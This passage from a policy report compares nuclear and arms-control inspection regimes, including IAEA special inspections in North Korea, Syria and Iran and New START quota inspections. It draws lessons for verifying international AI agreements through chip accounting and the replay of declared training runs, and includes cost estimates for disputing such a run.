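The agency first sought access without a formal demand by asking for explanations, holding talks in Vienna and Pyongyang, and proposing further visits. North Korea objected that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and that the agency was using another country's intelligence. The agency replied that military sites were not exempt, and that its own samples had raised the doubts before it asked to visit the sites.

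On 9 February 1993, about seven months after the inconsistencies emerged, Blix formally requested access to the two sites and to further records. On 25 February the Board declared that this access was essential and urgent. Dembinski reports that the United States had shared its intelligence with the Board, even though Libya and Syria were among the members. He thinks the detail in that intelligence weakened North Korea's claim that the sites were purely military.

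North Korea answered on 10 March that an American and South Korean military exercise prevented it from deciding whether to receive inspectors. Two days later it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It said it would not change its mind until the United States stopped its "nuclear threats" and the agency became impartial again. A member must give three months' notice before leaving, so the agency insisted that its rights remained in force during that period.

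The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, and reported it to the Security Council. It found that North Korea had denied inspectors the access they were entitled to. It also found that the agency could not verify that no plutonium had been diverted to weapons, but it did not find that North Korea had diverted any.

On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. According to Dembinski, pressure from China kept the Council from threatening sanctions. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT the day before it was due to take effect. It then allowed inspectors some maintenance work, such as changing tapes and batteries in surveillance equipment, but still refused the special inspection. When IAEA officials went to Pyongyang in September, North Korea demanded that the agency apologize for the request and that the Board's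 resolutions be withdrawn. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that North Korea dismissed the intelligence behind the request as "false information from the third country".

The delay gave North Korea time to make the original question harder to answer. In May 1994 it hurriedly removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how long the fuel had been there, which could have shown whether North Korea had already replaced the core once. In June the Board voted 28 to 1, with Libya opposed, to suspend most technical aid, but the penalty was largely symbolic. North Korea then left the IAEA.

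After former US president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that month, the United States and North Korea negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, it would receive two modern reactors worth about $4 billion and up to 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year. It did not have to open the two waste sites for about five years, and the key parts of the new reactors would not arrive until then.

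Dembinski calls this a reward for misconduct, because North Korea renegotiated an obligation it already had. He still thinks the United States was right to accept the deal. The risk of war was serious, and the deal also required North Korea to give up reprocessing, which the NPT allows.

The IAEA never got the answers it wanted. Its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes 17 rounds of technical talks that made no progress on the main issues. The Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

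### Why the agency did not demand one in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The agency later received information that the building had been a nuclear reactor, which Syria would have had to declare. Syria let inspectors visit the site in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria did not allow access to other places that the agency thought might be connected to the site.

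Heinonen argued in November 2010 that the agency should demand a special inspection at once. Satellite pictures, purchasing records and the uranium all suggested that Syria had been building a reactor to produce plutonium. No NPT member had been known to build one on that scale in secret. Syria was withholding documents and access to people and equipment, which made its information inadequate under paragraph 73. He thought hesitation would damage the agency's authority and make the case harder to resolve.

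The Director General also had reasons to hold back. The Board's members disagreed about what to do, so he could not be sure that they would support him as they had supported Blix. North Korea had shown that a state could respond to a demand for a special inspection by threatening to leave the NPT and then win concessions. The agency had already visited Dair Alzour, where an air strike had destroyed the building. Syria would probably have refused access to the other locations, where it had more to hide, if it had anything left to hide.

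In 2011 the agency concluded, without a special inspection, that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June and reported it to the Security Council, as it had done with North Korea. In October Syria offered access to Dair Alzour under certain conditions, but would not discuss the other locations. Eight years later, according to UNIDIR, there had been no further progress.

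Heinonen's argument is strongest on timing. The Board took almost four years from the bombing to find a breach, and a demand in 2008 might at least have forced its members to take sides sooner. A demand may not have produced more information, since Syria continued to refuse access even after the Board's finding.

### Iran before the 2025 strikes

Public reports of undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran appeared in 2002. Iran admitted inspectors to some sites in 2003, but after more than two years of investigation, the agency still could not resolve some important questions by September 2005. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that month and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, without a special inspection.

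The argument for demanding a special inspection in Iran was that its explanations had remained inadequate through years of inquiry. But Iran was cooperating to some extent, and a formal demand might have ended that. Each new visit or document also gave Iran's supporters a reason to ask for more time. Once the Board had evidence of undeclared work, it could find Iran in breach without Iran first refusing a special inspection.

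The Board found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025, this time because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Inspectors had asked about these sites for years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon joined in.

### Iran after the strikes

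The agency estimated that before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This would be enough for about ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. After the first attacks, Iran told the agency that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material (UN News, 2025), but it has not said what happened to the uranium.

At the end of June 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law, citing safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran later agreed with the agency on how to resume inspections at the bombed sites, but cancelled the agreement in November after the Board passed a resolution demanding information (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

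A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for IAEA supervision of nuclear work. US vice-president JD Vance said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back. Iran's deputy foreign minister replied that Iran would discuss access to the damaged sites only as part of a final agreement and after practical steps to lift sanctions (KBC's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*). Access was now a subject of bargaining, as it had been in North Korea in 1994.

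On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3 (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. The Board had put off this step three times since its finding in June 2025, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). Russia and China can veto any sanctions, so few people expected much from the vote. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

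In a report on 13 November, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. It proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Six days later Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, told the Board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the last quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". At the start of December, there was still no sign that Iran had let inspectors into the bombed sites.

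Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that holding his country responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). This is a serious argument about access since the strikes, but it does not explain the uranium traces behind the June 2025 finding, which the Board adopted before the strikes began.

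There is no public sign that the IAEA has asked Iran for a special inspection since the strikes. One reason may be that the agency already has the right to inspect Iran's declared plants, and Iran is refusing even that. A special inspection would matter more at a site like Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near the damaged Natanz plant. Grossi has said that inspectors have not been able to enter it, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA’s Grossi urges diplomacy, inspections with Iran* (2026).

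A formal demand would make it harder for Iran to present the dispute as one about safety at the bombed plants. But the Board has already found Iran in non-compliance and reported it, so another refusal would add little to the legal case. A demand could also make a settlement harder to reach. In 2020, when European governments started a formal dispute under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran said it might consider leaving the NPT.

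### Complementary access is a milder tool

A state that accepts an Additional Protocol must report on more of its nuclear activities, including research that uses no nuclear material. It must also let inspectors visit places throughout its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste stores. These visits are called complementary access, and inspectors can make them without alleging a breach.

South Korea's case shows how the protocol can expose a violation without a confrontation. Its protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, when it submitted its first wider declaration, it told the agency about secret experiments in 2000 that had enriched milligrams of uranium. The Director General called South Korea's failure to report these experiments and other work a matter of serious concern, but the Board did not report the country to the Security Council. The agency could have asked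 for a special inspection, in Heinonen's view, but did not need one because South Korea let it see everything it asked for.

The agency uses complementary access much more often than special inspections, and it has probably replaced them for many ordinary questions. Inspectors can request it without declaring the state's information inadequate, and a state used to such visits has less reason to treat one as an insult.

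The Additional Protocol has not replaced special inspections in the hardest cases, because states can choose whether to accept it. UNIDIR counts eight states that the Director General had reported to the Board by 2020 for breaching standard safeguards agreements, and none had a protocol in force at the time. Syria had not accepted one, and Iran applied one only provisionally as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, which is now defunct. When a state rejects this milder tool, the agency has only the special inspection, which it is reluctant to use.

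### Whether a neutral agency accuses more readily

The agency confronted North Korea, whereas no government has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection. It had advantages that a rival government would have lacked. Its own samples had revealed the mismatch, so it did not have to rely on intelligence from an adversary of North Korea. Blix could also present the request as a way to complete the inventory North Korea had submitted.

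The agency learned from laboratory work that something was missing, but it still needed the United States to tell it where to look. UNIDIR says that finding secret nuclear sites usually takes intelligence capabilities that the agency does not have. An inspectorate for AI could be in a similar position if it could check declared training runs but had to rely on governments to find undeclared ones.

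The agency has been much readier to report a breach than to demand a special inspection:

| State | What led the agency to the problem | Special inspection | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | The new government's own report | Yes, at Romania's request | Informed the Security Council |
| North Korea, 1993 | Samples that did not match its declaration | Demanded and refused | Found non-compliance and reported it |
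| Iran, 2002–06 | Public reports and the agency's inquiries | None | Found non-compliance and reported it |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Libya's own disclosure | None | Found non-compliance and informed the Security Council |
| South Korea, 2004 | South Korea's own declaration | None | Did not report it |
| Egypt, 2004–05 | Inconsistencies in its information | None | Did not report it |
| Syria, 2008–11 | Outside information and uranium particles | None | Found non-compliance and reported it |

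Even when it reported a breach, the agency often avoided the word "non-compliance". Its 2003 reports on Iran referred to a "failure to meet its obligations". Its reports on South Korea and Egypt were similarly restrained and left the judgement to the Board. This caution may have helped the agency keep its members' trust. According to UNIDIR, no member openly disputed the agency's technical findings in any of these cases, even when members disagreed about what to do next.

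The accused states were less convinced that the IAEA was neutral. North Korea said the agency had joined an American plot, and Iranian officials accuse Grossi of helping to justify military action. The attack on Iran came a day after the Board's finding. The timing does not show that the finding caused the attack, but other governments may now worry more about what could follow an adverse report.

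A neutral agency therefore makes it easier to say that a declaration is wrong. It is less help in demanding entry to a place the state wants to keep closed, because the agency then has to worry about whether the Board will support it, whether the state will expel its inspectors, and whether the Security Council will act.

### What a refusal is worth as evidence

A refusal should make others more suspicious only if a guilty state is more likely to refuse than an innocent one. Suppose that observers think there is a 30% chance that a state is hiding a violation, and that a guilty state would refuse an inspection 90% of the time. If *k* is the chance that an innocent state would also refuse, their suspicion after a refusal should be

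0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *k*).

If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time (*k* = 5%), a refusal raises suspicion from 30% to 89%. If they refuse 30% of the time, perhaps to protect military secrets, suspicion rises to 56%, and if they refuse 80% of the time, to only about 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a refusal can be much stronger evidence against some states than others.

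North Korea's refusal was fairly strong evidence that it had something to hide. It had already given a false account of its plutonium and hidden the sites, and the agency had offered to limit its inspectors' view of anything military. An innocent government would have had a good reason to let inspectors into a basement, because the inspection could have cleared its name.

Iran's refusal since June 2025 is harder to interpret. A government that had moved its uranium to build a weapon would keep inspectors away. A government with no such plan might do the same because it feared that inspection reports would help Israel or the United States choose targets, or because it wanted to trade access for an end to sanctions. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) makes the related point that the agency's inability to verify Iran's material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

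A refusal can also be useful without proving the original suspicion. When North Korea refused to let the inspectors in, it broke the safeguards agreement regardless of what was in the basement. The Board could therefore find North Korea in non-compliance without deciding how much plutonium it had made. An AI agreement could work the same way if it made refusing to open a committed training record a breach in itself.

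But such a finding matters only if someone will act on it. Although the Board supported Blix within weeks, the Security Council imposed no sanctions for the refusal. The refusal led instead to a deal in which North Korea received fuel and the promise of reactors while the two sites stayed closed. That outcome may have been better than a war, but it also showed other governments that they could gain more by refusing an inspection than by accepting one.

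## Why Washington and Moscow did inspect each other under strategic arms treaties

No government requested a chemical weapons inspection in Russia after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. That year, American teams inspected Russian missile, submarine and bomber bases under New START, and Russian teams had the same right in the United States. Each side had a quota of inspections it could use without accusing the other of anything.

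The nuclear treaties and a related treaty on conventional forces in Europe also had procedures for following up a suspicion. Governments' use of these procedures is much less well documented, and the inspected state could often refuse.

### The quotas and how far the two sides used them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked each side's opening declaration, watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, and then made short-notice visits to confirm that none had come back. Each side could make 20 of these visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for five more. American teams carried out almost 500 inspections of all kinds in about a decade.

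The Americans rehearsed before the treaty came into force. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* describes practice inspections at American sites and a staff with many Russian linguists, who would interpret for American teams abroad and escort Soviet inspectors in the United States.

Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at three missile plants under the INF Treaty and its successor. According to Baker, 30 monitors lived and worked beside each plant without going in. They made sure that anything big enough to contain a banned missile left through a gate where they could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it. Woolf (2011) reports in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that an American who had served at the Russian plant in Votkinsk recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect.

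START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, limited long-range nuclear weapons and provided for 12 kinds of inspection. Its quotas allowed each side 28 short-notice visits a year. Fifteen were to check updated figures or visit a few listed "suspect sites", ten were to check that missiles did not carry too many warheads, and three were to check that closed sites had stayed closed.

The visits often came in pairs. In April 2003 American inspectors spent four days with the Typhoon submarines at Nerpichya Bay in northern Russia. Around the same time, a Russian team spent four days at the submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia. Neither team found a violation, according to Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental group. Arms Control Today remarked that Russian teams had become so familiar in the United States that local newspapers ignored them.

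New START, in force from February 2011, reduced the quota to 18. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and eight were Type Two inspections, at storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and other places without deployed weapons. A Type One inspection combined two jobs that START I had counted separately, checking the base's figures and counting warheads, so the 18 visits were roughly equivalent to the old 28. The number of sites also fell, from 70 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I to 35 in Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. That works out at about twice as many checks per site.

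The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their annual inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). By early 2020 the two sides together had carried out 328, including four that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020). The limit of 36 a year allowed 324 inspections over the first nine treaty years. If the four in 2020 all took place after the tenth treaty year began on 5 February, both sides had used every inspection available to them in those nine years, which included Russia's annexation of Crimea and the mass expulsions of diplomats after the Salisbury poisoning.

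### A New START inspection from notice to report

Suppose that in 2015 the United States wanted to inspect a Russian missile base. At least 32 hours before its team landed, it told Russia which airport the inspectors would use, but not which base they had chosen. The team of up to ten people named the base only after it arrived. The base then had to stop moving missiles and large vehicles until the inspectors got there, and the Russian government provided transport and an escort.

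At the base, the escorts handed over a site diagram and said how many missiles were there and how many warheads each one carried. Every missile had a serial number in a database that the two governments shared, so the inspectors could check whether a particular missile was supposed to be there. They then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* outlines this procedure.

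Under START I, the host could cover the whole front end of a missile as long as inspectors could see that it held no more warheads than the rules allowed, so the inspectors did not necessarily learn how many were inside. New START required a separate cover for each warhead, which let the Russians hide the design of the warheads but not their number. Inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the figure Russia had declared for that missile.

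Before leaving, the team wrote a report that recorded anything still unclear. The negotiators had tried to leave little to argue about during inspections. The American government's analysis of the treaty, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, has separate parts on transport, site diagrams and serial numbers, and about 14 pages on inspectors' equipment.

Inspectors checked only one missile per visit, but their chance of catching a violation grew with repeated visits. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, checking one missile at random would have had a 10% chance of finding a violation. The chance would have risen to 65% over ten visits in a year and 88% over 20 visits in two years. Cheating on a smaller scale would have been much safer. If only one missile in 50 had carried extra warheads, a year's inspections would have had an 18% chance of finding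 any.

According to Woolf, the United States relied on satellites and data exchanges, not inspectors, to establish how many weapons Russia had, and used inspections to confirm the information. The visits also made it risky to keep illegal missiles among legal ones. Russia could have hidden missiles elsewhere, but this would have been expensive, and evidence of even one missile outside the declared sites would have raised the question of a violation.

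### The rights meant for suspicions

START I's suspect-site inspections were less confrontational than they sound, because they could take place only at sites on an agreed list. Their purpose was to check that nobody was secretly assembling mobile intercontinental missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The list had three sites on each side, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, and New START dropped these inspections. A site could be "suspect" simply because missiles could be assembled there. American monitors stopped watching the gate of a missile plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine in May 1995, by agreement with the Ukrainian government. After that, the plant was subject only to suspect-site inspections, according to DTRA, the American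 defence agency that took over the inspections.

A government that suspected a violation at some other place could ask for a "special access visit". It would first call a special session of the treaty's consultative commission to discuss an urgent concern about compliance. The other side had seven days to reply, and the session could last no more than 30 days. The accuser could propose a visit to the suspected site, but the other side could propose a different solution, and the two had to agree on the procedures for each visit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* compares this to a suspect-site inspection with a "right of refusal". American negotiators wanted to be able to protect their own sensitive sites, much as they did when they retreated from inspections anywhere under the Chemical Weapons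 Convention.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and similar weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Members could not refuse inspections of declared sites. They could also request a "challenge inspection" of any undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. The inspecting team only had to describe the area's boundaries. Despite the term "challenge", its state did not have to say that it suspected anything.

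The host then had two hours to accept or refuse. If it refused, it had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*. A refusal did not use up the other side's quota, so the inspectors could immediately choose another place.

The number of challenge inspections a state had to accept depended on how many units and sites it had declared as holding weapons limited by the treaty. In each of the three years when members were reducing their forces, a state with 200 such units and sites had to accept 20 inspections of declared sites. It also had to accept up to three challenge inspections, or 15% of that number. The percentage later rose to 23%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Periods*, part of an official American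 history.

American teams made 44 inspections in the treaty's opening months in 1992, including one challenge inspection, in Belarus (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations*). Over the next three years, they inspected 45 declared sites and carried out six challenge inspections. One of the six, which Russia could have refused, was in April 1994 at Arkhangelsk in northern Russia. The area contained coastal defence and naval aviation forces, which inspectors could not reach through declared-site inspections (Federation of American Scientists, *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*).

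| Right | Where inspectors could go | Could the host refuse? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I suspect-site inspection | Listed sites only | No | No published total |
| START I special access visit | Any place the accuser named, if the host agreed | Yes | No visit publicly recorded |
| European conventional forces challenge inspection | An undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres | Yes | 7 of 95 American inspections of declared or undeclared places, 1992–95 |

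The START I commission worked in private, so a special access visit could have taken place without becoming public. The European record is clearer, although these figures cover only American teams. Seven inspections in a little over three years is few, but the quota was meant to keep the number low. Governments were evidently willing to enter undeclared places on a rival's territory when they did not have to make an accusation first, and some hosts let them in even though they could have refused.

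### How commissions dealt with doubts

Inspectors sometimes met obstacles that might have hidden a violation or come from an honest disagreement about the rules. Under the European treaty, a team leader could record an "ambiguity" and continue the inspection. American leaders did this seven times in the same three years, always because the hosts had kept them out of part of a site. In April 1993, the site diagram at Marina Gorka in Belarus left out parts of the military base, and the escorts would not let the team into them. Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Fiser recorded the ambiguity and went on to inspect 240 pieces of equipment limited by the treaty. Belarusian officials maintained that only the inspected state could decide where a site ended.

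An ambiguity described what the inspectors could not see, so the team leader did not have to decide whether Belarus was cheating. Treaty members normally shared inspection reports with the consultative group, where diplomats could argue about boundaries.

Each of the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow had a similar body. Under START I, this was the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which usually met in Geneva. Either side could call a session, and the other had to attend. The discussions were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise, but the resulting written agreements normally were not.

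Soviet officials had resisted holding a session of the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission on the single question of costs. The START I negotiators learned from this and required START I's own commission to meet even if there was only one question to discuss. Much of its business was minor. On 19 December 1991, a week before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, the delegations agreed on what to call parking sites, according to the State Department's *Joint Statement on Designations for Parking Sites* (1991).

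A more serious question concerned Bershet', a Russian base for rail-mobile intercontinental missiles. American officials had noticed railway spurs near the entrance that were missing from the official site diagram. A missile train could in principle have used them without being on the declared site. The State Department's *Supplemental Documents START Treaty* (2002) records that the United States had "no further questions", on the understanding that nobody would use the spurs to base, store or maintain missiles or support equipment declared for the site.

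No one had accused Russia of hiding a train, and Russia did not have to admit that its diagram was misleading. The settlement also gave the United States something to check. Satellites could presumably see a train parked on the spurs, and Russia could no longer blame a harmless gap in the drawing. But published settlements are a poor guide to how often this worked, because questions the commission failed to resolve would have left little public trace.

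### The dispute over the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's ban had no end date, but its inspection provisions expired in 2001, 13 years after the treaty came into force. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned land-based cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American officials had raised the matter privately the year before. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too, including by placing missile defence launchers in Europe that Russia said could also fire cruise missiles.

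The Special Verification Commission existed to handle such disputes. It had last met in 2003, according to Tabirian (2016), in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*. It did not meet again until November 2016, more than two years after the public charge. By then both governments had taken public positions that would have been embarrassing to abandon.

In January 2019 Russia invited journalists and foreign military officers to see the missile's launch container at an exhibition centre near Moscow. Russian officers said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just below the limit. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could tell how far a missile would fly by looking at it, and that Russia had chosen what to show. The following month the United States gave notice that it was withdrawing, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

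If INF inspections had continued for longer, they might have made the 9M729 missile harder to deploy, but they probably would not have settled the argument over it. Inspectors visited listed sites to look for types of missile that both sides had agreed to ban. The argument was about the 9M729's range, and the evidence came from flight tests. According to American intelligence, Russia had fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed some tests from fixed launchers, so the violation was clear only to someone who had followed both series of tests and could show that they used the same missile. The United States did not want to reveal fully how it had done this.

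Baker credits nuclear verification with detecting violations, including the development of a banned type of missile, presumably this one. But detection did not bring Russia back into compliance, and the two governments never agreed on a test that could have proved either of them wrong.

### How the inspections stopped

The COVID-19 pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020. The United States was ready to resume by June 2022, according to The Washington Times (2023). But on 8 August, according to the chronology in NTI's *New START Treaty*, Russia announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection. Russia attributed the withdrawal to sanctions on flights and visas, which it said made it harder for its inspectors to reach the United States than for Americans to reach Russia. The two sides were due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed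 the meeting.

At the end of January 2023, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. By then the United States had not inspected Gadzhiyevo, the Northern Fleet's base for missile submarines, for three years, according to The Barents Observer's *Three years without one single on-site US nuclear weapons inspection at base* (2023). Russia said it would be inappropriate to invite the American military to its nuclear sites in the circumstances, according to a wire report in the Newcastle Herald. The war in Ukraine was nearly a year old, and the United States was arming Ukraine.

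In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia said it would keep to the limits on weapons, but it stopped supplying data and notifications, and the United States began withholding its own in return. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but his offer did not include inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and President Trump called for a new one instead of an extension. The expiry removed the legal limits on both arsenals, but inspections had already been suspended for almost six years.

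### Whether quotas, reciprocity or counting explains the inspections

Between 2011 and early 2020, the United States and Russia inspected each other 328 times under New START and never under the challenge procedure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both countries belonged to both treaties, so how open or secretive their governments were cannot fully explain the difference. Part of the reason is probably that a challenge inspection requires an accusation. Quota inspections, like those under New START, normally find nothing, so the penalty for finding nothing (*f* in the threshold formula) is close to zero.

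An annual quota also makes inspection a job for permanent staff. START I let each side list up to 400 approved inspectors, who had to be trained, cleared and sent on inspections. Inspections not used during the year did not carry over to the next.

But the two treaties also differ in what inspectors look for. New START inspectors went to bases that Russia had declared, to check weapons it was allowed to have, whereas inspectors in a chemical weapons challenge would look for something that should not exist. And Russia's refusal in 2022 shows that a quota cannot keep inspections going once one side decides to stop them.

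Reciprocity helps explain both why the inspections continued for years and how they ended. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said that when Russia declared an inspection, the American side would declare one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine). By October 2012, the United States had conducted 14 inspections that treaty year and Russia had conducted 12, according to an official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. Each government knew that if it obstructed the other's inspectors, its own might be obstructed too. Russia used reciprocity to justify stopping inspections in 2022, and the United States withheld data in 2023 on the same principle.

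In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) also emphasise the balance between the two countries. They rated the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, and START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54) scored highest. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although the weapons it bans are extremely dangerous. The researchers attribute the strong rules mainly to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand them. The scores come from a two-day research event and depend partly on weights the researchers chose. They also measure the treaties' written rules rather than how governments used them, so they are better evidence of why the two sides agreed to inspections than of why they carried them out.

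The inspections were useful because missiles are large and few. According to Woolf, Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year after the Cold War. Inspectors could count the missiles, read their serial numbers and compare the results with a list, so a visit usually ended with an answer that both sides accepted. The 9M729 dispute was about what a missile could do, and the two sides could not agree on what evidence would settle it.

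These explanations are hard to separate because the strategic treaties had all three features at once. Counting probably mattered most to whether an inspection could settle anything, and the quota probably mattered most to whether officials would ask for one. Both depended on each government's belief that it was getting as much access as it gave.

### Which of these features AI training could share

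An AI agreement could easily include a quota. Each side might make a fixed number of visits a year to the other's declared data centres, or randomly audit its computing records a fixed number of times. Officials would get used to making and receiving these checks.

Reciprocity would be harder to arrange if one country's AI developers were well ahead, since that country might expect to reveal more than it learned. Russia made a similar objection while negotiating New START. START I had required both sides to share the data that missiles broadcast during test flights, and Russia complained that this had become unfair because it was testing new missiles while the United States was testing only old ones. The two countries compromised by exchanging data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. An equal number of visits to data centres might likewise be acceptable, even if one side's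 data centres would reveal more.

Most strategic weapons belonged to the two governments, but private companies own many of the data centres that an AI agreement would cover, and some of those data centres are in third countries. The nuclear treaties offer a partial precedent for inspecting sites in third countries. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors worked in the Soviet Union and also in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where Soviet missiles had been based. The East German and Czechoslovak governments had to consent, and the government of any country where a rival's companies rented computers would have to consent too.

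Inspectors can also count AI chips and record their serial numbers. Baker outlines a system of chip accounts, with separate checks for chips diverted to undeclared sites and for tampering at known ones. He notes that data centre locations should be no harder to disclose than those of nuclear weapon bases, which Washington and Moscow shared. But monitors at a missile plant could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, whereas a chip fits in a pocket. A large data centre may contain tens of thousands of chips, so inspectors would have to check samples.

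Even a perfect count of chips would show only how much computing a state could do. If an agreement limited the number of chips in one place, inspectors could check that limit much as they checked warheads. If it limited the size of a training run or the data used in one, they would face a problem closer to that of the 9M729, since identical racks of chips can do entirely different work. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting than on deep access to systems and training data, which they think is much harder to put in place.

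The rule that missiles must stay at declared sites may be more useful for AI than the warhead count. If states had to declare every large cluster of advanced chips, an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever it was computing. The accuser would only have to show that the cluster existed and had not been declared. But a government that split its chips among many small sites would be much harder to catch than one that kept a missile on a launcher at an undeclared site.

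## What a dispute over a declared training run would cost

In principle, a rival could check a declared training run without entering anyone else's data centre, by repeating the run and comparing fingerprints. Under Verde, the refereed procedure described earlier, most of the computing would be done before any dispute began, because someone first has to repeat the whole run. Finding the first false step after that takes fairly little computing.

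### Computing time and money

Once two results differ, both parties rerun part of the work to narrow the dispute. If each has saved *N* checkpoints, they first rerun 1/*N* of the steps, then 1/*N* of that stretch, and so on. As Arun and colleagues show, the total is

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + …

of the original run. This adds up to 1/(*N* − 1), or 5.3% with 20 checkpoints and 1.0% with 100.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing AI uses, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million, at rental prices of about $2 an hour. On the same assumptions, and with 100,000 H100s for each party, a dispute over a run of this size would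 cost:

| | Operations | H100-hours | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's full run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 246 million | $490 million | 103 days |
| Narrowing the dispute with 20 checkpoints (each party) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 13 million | $26 million | 5 days |
| Narrowing the dispute with 100 checkpoints (each party) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 million | $5 million | 1 day |

With 20 checkpoints, the challenger would spend about $516 million, 95% of it on the full run.

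These figures are rough, because xAI's public statements about Grok 4 are vague. The estimate of 246 million hours implies that the chips ran at about 57% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is rather high. At 40%, the run would have taken about 350 million hours. Epoch AI uses prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour in another estimate. These ranges put the cost of the full run between $370 million and $1.05 billion, and the cost of the narrowing between $19 million and $55 million for each party. Newer runs may be larger, since the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

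Either the American or the Chinese government could afford this if it strongly suspected a serious violation. Chips may be harder to spare than money, because the challenger would have to divert 100,000 of them from its own AI work for more than three months. The side with fewer advanced chips would find this harder, so a right to dispute runs would be worth less to it.

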